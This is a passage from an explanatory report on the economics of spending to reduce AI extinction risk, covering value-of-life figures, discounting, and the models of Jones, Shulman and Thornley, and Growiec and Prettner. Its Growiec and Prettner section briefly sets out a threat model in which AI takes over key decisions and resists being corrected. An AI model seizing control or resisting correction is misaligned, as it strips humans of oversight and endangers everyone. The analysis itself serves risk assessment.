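For a 1% risk and payments over a decade, Jones's $100,000 is too high by less than a fifth, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about the probability. An analyst who accepts Hubinger's estimate of 10% can't multiply that figure by ten, because the resulting $1 million is too high by a factor of almost three. One person could borrow to spread the payments over a longer period, but humanity as a whole can't because it has nobody to borrow from.

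Income limits what people can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they might demand to accept it. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, noted that people might demand an infinite sum to face a one-in-two chance of death. For small risks the two amounts should be similar, which is why wage premiums, a form of compensation, can stand in for willingness to pay. For large risks, the choice between the two measures depends on who has the right to decide. Calculations based on willingness to pay take the danger as given and assume that the public has to buy safety. If the public has a right not to be exposed to the danger by AI companies, the relevant sum is the compensation it would require.

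### When the risk is tiny

Posner also thought that the price of risk falls when the risk is very small. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he considered a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared might destroy the Earth, and he put the chance at one in 10 million a year. Johnson (2009) criticizes his calculation in detail in *The Black Hole Case*.

Wage studies at the time implied a VSL of about $5 million. Posner conjectured that willingness to pay shrinks faster than the risk does, perhaps to nothing for extremely small risks, so he lowered the VSL to $50,000. That valued six billion lives at $300 trillion, which he doubled as a rough allowance for future lives and then discounted to about $500 trillion. The chance of disaster over the accelerator's ten years of operation was one in a million, so the expected loss was $500 million. The accelerator's research benefits exceeded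 its costs by only $400 million, so Posner concluded that it might not be worth running.

Johnson objects that the value of a life can't depend on the odds of losing it: "Dead is dead." If people pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks, they are reasoning badly about those risks, and cost-benefit analysis is supposed to correct such mistakes. At $5 million per life, the lives of everyone then alive would be worth $30 quadrillion, and the expected loss from the accelerator would be $30 billion, sixty times Posner's figure. Johnson also shows that the original result was fragile, since the same calculation gives a gain of $1.1 billion with $35,000 per life and somewhat higher research benefits.

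Posner's figures imply severely inconsistent preferences. A person would pay $5,000 to remove a single risk of one in 1,000, but only $50 in total to remove 10,000 separate risks of one in 10 million, which add up to about the same risk. Posner could answer that the method measures what people would pay, whether or not their preferences are consistent. But what evidence there is also tends to contradict his figures. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys on health risks in 1999 and found that people's offers usually changed too little with the size of the risk. People typically offer more than a tenth as much money for a tenth of the protection, so the implied VSL rises as the risk gets smaller.

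The conjecture matters little for AI at the probabilities researchers give. A 1% risk over a decade is about one in 1,000 a year, or ten times the 1-in-10,000 change that VSL studies often use. Even a programme that removed a hundredth of that 1% risk would lower each person's chance of death by one in 10,000. Posner's discount would apply only if AI were thousands of times less dangerous than the surveys suggest, or if the programme were very small.

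### Many deaths together

If a hundred people each face a separate 1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if they face a 1% chance of all dying together. Multiplying a probability by the VSL treats the two cases as equal, although many writers on catastrophe assume that people find the shared risk worse.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), by the economists Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, reviewed studies of how people choose between shared and separate risks. It found more evidence against a special aversion to many people dying together than for it. Such an aversion can also conflict with fairness, because it favors separate risks, where one person in a group of 100 might die while the other 99 live, over a shared risk that singles nobody out. There is therefore little support for raising the value of a statistical life (VSL) merely because the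 deaths would happen together.

Most of that research, however, concerns accidents that leave the rest of society intact. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey about extinction, in which only 23% of respondents judged it to be uniquely bad compared with the death of nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Because the answers changed so much with the prompt, they are a poor basis for putting a monetary value on avoiding extinction.

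Johnson raises the opposite possibility, that extinction should count for less because nobody would be left to grieve. He notes that American courts award no damages for death itself. Relatives can sue for their own loss, and an estate can sue for pain before death, but someone who instantly kills a person with no family may owe nothing. By this reasoning, a quick extinction would count as no loss. Johnson makes the argument partly to show how little the usual formulas help.

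The argument fails against the VSL, which measures what people would pay beforehand to reduce their own risk of death. It doesn't include the grief of survivors, and damages awarded after a death measure something else. Extinction would also destroy things that an ordinary death leaves intact. A parent at risk of dying in a car crash can expect the children to live and inherit the house. It is hard to believe that the same parent would pay less to avoid a disaster that would also kill the children.

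The value of avoiding a death may also depend on how people would die. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest the same for nuclear winter and engineered plagues. How people would rank death by AI is unknown. Neither Shulman and Thornley's calculation nor Jones's draws on a survey of what people would pay to lower that risk, so both rely on values estimated from road and workplace risks.

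Jones gives one example of a danger shared by a whole population. Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the country gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP as people cut back their activity. This shows that societies will bear large costs when a shared risk is visible, but it doesn't establish a price for avoiding that risk. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so comparing the two figures leaves out the deaths that the precautions prevented. Jones also says there is little sense that the amount was optimal.

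### Benefits that arrive later

Governments give less weight to future benefits, partly because people prefer to have them sooner and partly because money invested elsewhere would earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate d, a benefit B that arrives in n years is worth B / (1 + d)^n today.

| $1 trillion of benefit arriving in | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
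| 100 years | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

The official American discount rates have changed twice in three years. Guidance from 2003 set them at 3% and 7%, the Biden administration replaced these with 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration then restored the older guidance, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the reversal to February 2025. EPA (2026) applies 3% and 7% to the costs of its turbine rule.

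For a ten-year programme, the timing of the benefit matters about as much as the discount rate. Shulman and Thornley start from a value of $1.27 trillion for cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They assume that all the benefit comes in the tenth year and discount it at 7%, which gives $646 billion. At 3% it would be $945 billion. At 7%, but with the benefit in the middle of the decade, it would be $906 billion.

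### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. Johnson shows how quickly this loss can dominate a calculation. He values a year of life at $129,000 and assumes that six billion people will be alive at any time until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in five billion years, which puts the loss at $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴). Reducing the probability of such a loss by even a trillionth would justify almost any expense.

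Discounting removes most of this value. At 3% a year, Johnson's five billion years of human life are worth about $26 quadrillion, less than the $30 quadrillion he gets from valuing the people alive at the time at $5 million each. Everything more than a century away contributes about 5% of the $26 quadrillion. Many philosophers reject this result because they see no reason why a death should matter less for coming later. An economist who applies the official discount rates in effect rejects their view. Jones gives future generations no weight in his central case, and including them raises the best budget in his model.

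Shulman and Thornley have moral sympathy for future generations but think a democratic government's case for reducing risk should not depend on them. Many citizens don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. That premise would also justify extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk. A government that followed it consistently might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to train people to rebuild civilization in sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government. A case based on the lives of present citizens avoids this problem. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans alive today would receive $517 billion, or about 80%, of the benefit in their calculation.

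Shulman and Thornley argue that the calculation should count what citizens would pay to protect the distant future, just as it counts their other preferences. If each American would pay $5 a year, an amount chosen for illustration, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild. Analysts often leave out what people would pay for benefits to others, because anyone who cares about what others gain should also care about what those others pay. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not have to pay for today's refuges, so no such cost offsets their gain.

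The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the future is worth as much as these arguments suppose, even for someone who gives future people full weight. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he asks what happens if the danger continues. If humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r.

At Shulman and Thornley's 17% risk per century, the expected value of the future is about 4.9 centuries' worth, far below Johnson's 50 million. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds only f × v, where v is the value of one century, because the people it saves still have to survive all the later centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore add just one century's worth of value, and cutting it by one percentage point, from 17% to 16%, would add about 6% of that.

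The estimate is much higher if this century is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century afterwards. Humanity could then expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survived this one, so the same cut of one percentage point would be worth about 100 centuries, some 1,700 times the earlier estimate. People who worry about AI often expect something like this, for instance because they think a well-aligned AI would protect humanity from later dangers. Thorstad argues that they need to defend this assumption separately, since a high estimate of the present risk doesn't show that later risks will be low. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he adds that common estimates also assume enormous future populations without considering how populations grow.

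Thorstad's criticism weakens arguments for safety spending that rely on trillions of future lives, but it does not affect the central calculations of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley.

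## What share of national income does Charles Jones's model recommend?

Jones's central result is that Americans should spend 15.8% of national income a year for ten years on reducing AI risk, even if they care only about people alive today. He set out the full model in a March 2025 working paper and kept the same calibration and simulation results in a talk that August. The latest version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is a chapter in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its abstract repeats the headline figures but extends the working paper's time frame for the danger from the next decade to "the next decade or two".

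### The Covid comparison

Jones's argument starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of its people. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

The pandemic figure is a share of one year's income. By simple proportion, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year over ten years. This annual share is about a twelfth of Jones's central figure.

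Jones calls the comparison suggestive and doesn't base his argument on it. The pandemic was short, and the 4% may have been much less than people would have paid. Using an earlier model and an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid Covid.

The two dangers also differ in who benefits from the spending. Chevalier points out that people who stay at home mainly protect themselves, and that a government can give its own citizens a vaccine first. Work that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. The economist Danial Lashkari raises a more basic difference in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He notes that Covid deaths and the costs of avoiding them were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI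 risk would consist of. He suggests climate change as another parallel, and puts American spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP.

Chevalier looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough figures, the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a large part of it was 2.4 in a million before NASA began working to deflect them. She guesses that this work halved the risk for about $3 billion. Over ten years, that would prevent about 4,100 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, for about $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses for a danger ten years away, and a value that low would reduce his recommended budget to zero.

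But asteroid spending may be a poor guide to what people want. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and she suggests the public may have trouble judging such small probabilities. She also accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk.

### The rule for the best budget

Jones's model has one representative person, who has an income y. They spend x on mitigation and consume the rest, c. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. People who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, whose value is V, and a factor β discounts this value because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximize

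u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the enjoyment they get from consumption during the period.

At the best x, moving one more dollar from consumption to mitigation makes them neither better nor worse off. The enjoyment they lose equals the expected value of the life they save:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Here u′(c) is the enjoyment from the last dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the marginal return on mitigation.

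Jones rewrites this in terms of the share of income spent, s, using an elasticity, η. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so −δ′(x) is the same as η × δ / x. Substituting this and dividing both sides by u′(c) × c gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

For a quick estimate, Jones uses what he considers low values. He assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, an elasticity of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and values remaining life at the usual 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best budget is just under 1.8% of income.

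Jones became more cautious about this estimate between versions. In January 2025, he wrote that spending at least 1.8% was "likely optimal", and by March he wrote that it "could be optimal". In July, he reached the same 1.8% with ten times the elasticity and one-tenth the risk.

The estimate also doesn't show whether to start spending. The elasticity depends on how much people already spend, and it is zero at zero spending because a 1% increase from zero is still zero. Assuming that the elasticity is at least 0.01 therefore assumes that some spending is already worthwhile. Jones acknowledges that the estimate ignores how the elasticity changes with spending, which the full model is meant to account for.

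### The risk curve

The full model needs a curve that relates spending to risk. If δ₀ is the baseline risk, φ is the avoidable share and ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that one full year of GDP removes, then spending a share s of GDP for ten years leaves a risk of

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(10s)].

In the central case, where φ and ξ are both one half, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

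Jones also adjusts the 180 years of consumption for the ten-year wait before the danger arrives. An average American of 40 has about 40 years left but will have only 30 by then, which reduces the value to 135 years. Discounting at about 1% a year reduces it to 122.

With these numbers, the best budget satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ₀ × (1 − s)².

The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, because spending a year's GDP halves the avoidable risk and the spending lasts ten years. The 423 is 6.93 × ½ × 122. The left side grows as spending uses up the opportunities to reduce risk. The last term reflects Jones's assumption that giving up a dollar hurts four times as much when consumption is halved. When the risk is 1%, both sides equal about 3 at s = 15.8%.

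Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| One-fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths of the risk is avoidable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
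| A year of GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| $5 million per life | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| $15 million per life | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the value of life has the same effect on the budget as halving the risk, because the formula multiplies the two. More effective spending can shrink the recommended budget, here from 15.8% to 12.5% of national income.

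In the last case, Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American alive today. He describes this as tripling the value of life, but tripling the 122 gives a budget of 27.4%. The published 29.5% results if the ten-year wait shortens only the lives of people alive now, which makes sense because the future generation is not yet born.

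### Why a third of the simulations recommend nothing

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share from 0% to 100%, and the fraction removed by spending a year of GDP from 0% to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Every value within a range was equally likely.

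The resulting budgets averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. When he instead gave some weight to future people, the average was 18.4% and the best budget was zero in 15% of the runs.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP, by ξ and by the number of years. If the result is below one, the best budget is zero. In the central case, people would pay about 60% of a year's GDP, and the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, well above one. It would fall below one if the avoidable share were a fifth as large, or if the baseline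 risk were 0.1%.

A run can fail this test even if none of its inputs is extreme. Suppose the risk is 0.6%, 30% of it is avoidable, and spending a year of GDP removes 30% of the avoidable part, with everything else as in the central case. Each of these three inputs is roughly half to two-thirds of its central value, but together they reduce the return on the first dollar to about 78 cents. Such combinations are common because Jones lets all three inputs range down to zero.

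The best budget is above zero but below 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of the runs. In the central case, it is zero at a risk of 0.236% and reaches 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, at a risk of 0.259%. The budget rises this fast because the return on spending falls so slowly in the model. After the country has spent 1% of GDP a year for ten years, about $3.1 trillion, the next dollar still removes 93% as much risk as the first.

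The average of 8.1% is also not what a planner who doesn't know the inputs should spend, because each run finds the right budget for someone who knows them all. If the danger is ten years away and the other inputs vary as Jones assumes, his equation gives an uncertain planner a budget of about 12% of GDP. Cases where spending saves many lives count for more in that calculation than cases where it achieves little.

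### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

Ten years of spending at the recommended 15.8% of GDP would cost more than removing the whole risk is worth. The model apparently recommends this much because its units don't match. Jones sets income equal to 1. In his calculation of how much risk the spending removes, that 1 is ten years of GDP, since a footnote in the March paper sets one year's GDP at a tenth of it. But when he values life at 180, the 1 is one year of consumption. The equation therefore counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

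Counting the cost in all ten years means dividing 423 by ten, ignoring the small effect of discounting within the decade. At a risk of 1% and zero spending, the right side of the equation is then 0.42, less than the 1 on the left. Unless Jones intends the units differently, the best budget in his central case is zero.

A calculation without the equation gives the same result. In the central case, the first dollars reduce risk at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points for each year of GDP spent. With GDP at $31 trillion, the first $1 billion would prevent about 37 expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $10 million each, those lives are worth about $370 million, a little over a third of the cost.

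The correction shows that Jones's assumption about effectiveness is too pessimistic to support his conclusion, because halving the avoidable risk takes $31 trillion in his central case. It doesn't show that society should spend nothing. The budgets below keep his 1% risk, his avoidable share and his value of life, count all ten years of cost, and change only the price of halving the avoidable risk. Jones has not published these budgets, which are calculated from his equation.

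| Cost of halving the avoidable risk | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | In dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's central case) | 0% | 0 |
| $4.6 trillion | 2.1% | $670 billion |
| $310 billion | 0.54% | $170 billion |
| $31 billion | 0.09% | $27 billion |

At a 1% risk, the corrected model recommends spending at most about 2.1% of GDP a year, however effective the spending is. This is consistent with Gordon and Loeb's limit of about 37% of the expected loss. The avoidable loss here is worth about 61% of a year's GDP, and 37% of that, spread over ten years, is just under 2.3% of GDP a year.

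Jones's more modest claims hold up better. The corrected model recommends spending at least 1% of GDP if halving the avoidable risk costs between about $800 billion and $10 trillion. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones (2026) says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. The corrected model recommends at least that much if halving the avoidable risk costs between about $160 billion and $12 trillion. This range is wide, but nobody knows whether the true cost lies within it.

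### From a survey answer to a budget

Jones doesn't calculate a separate budget for each survey, so the table below applies his equation to the earlier estimates. It converts them to a risk per decade by assuming the risk is constant, and takes all other inputs from his central case. These budgets are calculated from his model, and only the 15.8% is his own published result.

| Estimate | Risk per decade | Budget by the published equation | Budget with ten years of cost |
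|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Tournament experts: 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 5.6% | 0% |
| AI researchers, 2023 median: 5% in 100 years | 0.51% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Jones's central assumption | 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Toby Ord: 10% in 100 years | 1.05% | 16.3% | 0% |
| AI researchers, 2023 mean: 14.4% in 100 years | 1.5% | 20.5% | 0% |
| A 5% risk within the decade | 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
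| Evan Hubinger: at least 10% within the decade | 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

In the published equation, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 0.24% per decade. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk well below that threshold, and its experts put it above. With the same model and the same value of life, recommended spending is therefore zero under the superforecasters' estimate and about $1.7 trillion a year under the experts'.

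If all ten years of cost are counted, the threshold rises to about 2.4% per decade. None of the estimates that cover a century reaches it if the risk is spread evenly over that time. Hubinger's estimate does, because he expects so much of the danger in the next ten years. The most important disagreement is then about how soon AI could cause extinction, rather than whether it could at all.

The period an estimate covers greatly affects the result in either column. An analyst who mistook the researchers' 5% risk over a century for a ten-year risk would raise the published budget from 8.6% to 32.6% of GDP. Jones's August 2025 slides could encourage this mistake, because they put the surveys' 5% median next to the Covid death rate without giving the period the median covers.

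The recommended share also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts comes to about a 1.4% chance per decade of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the recommended budget under the published equation would be 19.5% of GDP. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be 0.14% per decade and the budget would be zero.

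Some safety projects could be worthwhile even where the table shows a budget of zero. In Jones's central case, the first $10 billion removes only about one part in 9,000 of the baseline risk. A programme that removed one part in 100 for the same price would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate. The model can't represent such a programme because its curve doesn't allow for a small set of unusually good projects at the start.

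### Could an economy absorb so much money?

The published result depends most on the assumption that safety work could usefully absorb trillions of dollars. The central-case budget is about $4.9 trillion a year, or roughly 16% of GDP, whereas Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. Even the lower figure of 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, is hard to picture as a research budget. It would come to about $16 million a year for each of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts wrote to for its 2024 survey.

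Computing power and work outside research could each absorb much more money than salaries could. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend the money, and supposes that it would pay for leading computer scientists, a great deal of computing, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. In his July 2025 talk, Jones listed the evidence on effectiveness among his open questions. A month later, he asked whether the answer might be to slow down and invest in safety research, or to concentrate on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine.

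The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that reducing the risk requires slowing AI, people would mostly have to give up income and medical advances, and few of those losses would appear in any safety budget. In a related criticism, Lashkari says the model treats safety spending and AI development as separate choices, even though most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

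Jones studied that trade-off in a 2024 paper, which he summarizes in the August 2025 slides. He asked what one-time risk of AI killing everyone people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Under one common assumption, they would accept a 33% risk, but if the value falls faster, they would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the more cautious people would accept about 25%, since they would be trading one risk of death for another. Anyone who proposes spending 15.8% of GDP by slowing AI down therefore has to count the lost cures as a harm of the slowdown.

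The model also assumes that the planner sets the budget once, before the danger arrives. Lashkari points out that people will learn about the danger as they develop and use AI. A government could start with a smaller programme and expand it if the danger looked greater, but waiting would be harmful if the danger arrived quickly or research took years to produce results. He also asks whether a planner who distrusts every available probability should prepare for the worst plausible one. Using the top of Jones's 0% to 2% range would raise the published budget to 23.2% of GDP, but with ten years of cost the budget would still be zero unless safety spending were more effective than Jones assumes.

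## Why do other analyses recommend such different amounts?

Published figures other than Jones's range from about $10 billion over a decade to almost everything people consume, every year, forever. Much of the spread comes from authors answering different questions. Some priced a list of projects, others calculated what perfect safety would be worth, and a few asked whether to build AI at all.

### Pricing a list of projects

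Shulman and Thornley started from things the US government could buy and estimated what each would cost for ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biological defences in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
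| Steps to lower the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They use $400 billion in the test, which leaves a margin for higher costs. AI accounts for about 3% of the listed total.

They then assume that the whole programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They support this number with a thought experiment, claiming that if there were a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own in 2025, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. This restates the assumption in a form that is easier to judge, and they admit that a full defence would take more space than they have. Since they put the total risk at 1.85%, the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of it.

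If such a catastrophe would kill five in nine people, the reduction in risk prevents 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $7 million per death, preventing them is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting.

Shulman and Thornley chose those inputs to be cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the fall in risk. With that estimate, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the programme is worth $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times its cost. The cautious inputs gave a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. The larger fall in risk multiplies that ratio by five, and the other two changes together multiply it by about 2.5.

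The programme does less well by the standards of health economics. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point fall at $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At the $50,000 that American health analysts often use, the same fall would be worth about $206 billion, so the programme would need to lower the risk by almost 0.2 points to justify its cost.

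Most of the money is for biological measures, which cost about $30 billion a year and can also be justified without forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, a 1% chance each year, so the measures would have to prevent one in five of them to achieve that reduction. The AI spending can't be justified this way because there is no comparable historical record for AI.

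The overall ratio also provides little information about AI, because the programme would pass by the same margin if the $10 billion for AI achieved nothing and the other measures delivered the full 0.1 points.

Taken alone, the AI spending breaks even on the cautious inputs if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, which prevents about 2,800 expected American deaths. Toby Ord's estimate for AI comes to about 1.05% per decade, so the spending would have to remove 1/680 of that risk to break even. On the inputs Shulman and Thornley prefer, removing 1/1,700 would be enough.

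The AI spending does not meet that threshold if it is only as effective as Jones assumes. In his central case, the first $10 billion prevents about 370 expected American deaths. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, that is about 13 cents of benefit per dollar. Someone who accepts every other number in their test could therefore still reject the AI spending.

### What perfect safety would be worth

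Growiec and Prettner leave out the cost of safety measures and calculate what complete safety would be worth to humanity. They break the danger from AI into four steps. First, transformative AI has to arrive, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁). Then it has to take over the important decisions (p₂). After a takeover, people die out or permanently lose power if the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃). The same happens if its goals are good at first but turn out to need correction, and the AI resists being corrected (p₄). The overall probability is

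p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%.

A takeover also brings the largest possible gains. Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year while people remain in charge, because slow human decisions hold it back. In their main case, a well-aligned AI that takes over raises growth to 30% a year. So they first ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept for that growth.

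The recommended amount depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number usually called θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of enjoyment. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total enjoyment approaches a ceiling. People already near that ceiling would gain little from explosive economic growth compared with what they would lose from extinction.

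Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. At that value, the planner should accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner should never accept AI.

These limits are so strict partly because the calculation puts a very high value on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. That figure would make sense if someone had entered annual consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. It puts people very near the ceiling, where another dollar is worth almost nothing, so a year of life is worth a very large number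 of dollars.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead starts from the VSL. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. The table below gives Growiec and Prettner's limits, the value of life those limits imply, and the limits that follow if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The last two columns are calculated from Growiec and Prettner's model.

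| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At θ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner in effect value a year of life at about $20 million, at least 25 times Kip Viscusi's estimate. With a value based on what people pay for safety, the acceptable risk still falls as θ rises, but stays at several per cent.

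Their second question is how much humanity should pay if it can't stop AI. They compare a risky future with a safe one in which everyone gives up a fixed share of consumption every year, and look for the share that makes the two equally good. They do this only for θ = 1, where the implied value of life is close to Viscusi's. For a chance p of immediate extinction, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is

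1 − e^(−20.8 × p).

About half of the 20.8 reflects the value of life at today's level of consumption, and the rest reflects the growth that extinction would prevent. A 10% risk gives the 87.5% of consumption mentioned earlier, and a 1% risk gives 19%.

The people in this calculation expect their incomes to grow by 30% a year, so after giving up 87.5% of their consumption they would return to today's level in about seven years and be far richer than we are after that. The high figure does not depend entirely on such rapid growth, since the planner would still give up 71% if AI raised growth to only 5%.

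Growiec and Prettner also report that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year "even for Yann LeCun's low p(doom) estimates". For this case they set both p₃ and p₄ at 1%, with the second danger arriving after 50 years. In their main case the planner would give up 25%, and the lowest figure across all the growth and discount rates they tried is 12%.

But those probabilities apply only after AI has taken over, and a sceptic like LeCun doubts that it will. To match his overall estimate of less than 0.01%, Growiec and Prettner suggest a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. The payment calculation therefore uses a risk about 200 times the one they attribute to him. Including the chances of arrival and takeover lowers the payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%. For the United States that is roughly $27 billion a year, still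 a large sum given a sceptic's estimates but far less than a tenth of consumption.

The same correction applies to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which Growiec and Prettner match with a 2% chance of a takeover and a 10% chance of each of the two later dangers. A planner who assumed the takeover was certain would pay 93.9% of consumption, but one who used all four probabilities would pay about 5%.

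### Several catastrophes at once

Humanity also faces pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and it can't spend most of its income on each. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that projects which each pass a cost-benefit test on their own can fail it when society undertakes them together.

In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both today and at that date. Considered separately, each project is worth 40% of consumption, so both seem good value. The table gives consumption as a share of today's level. Welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), so numbers closer to zero are better.

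| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| One | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Both | 42% | 42% | −4.73 |

Preventing exactly one of the two disasters is best, though preventing both is still better than preventing neither. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts more. The first project alone is worth 40% of consumption, but the two together are worth 60%, not 80%. Someone who has already given up 40% would therefore give up only a third of what remains for the second project, which costs 35% of it.

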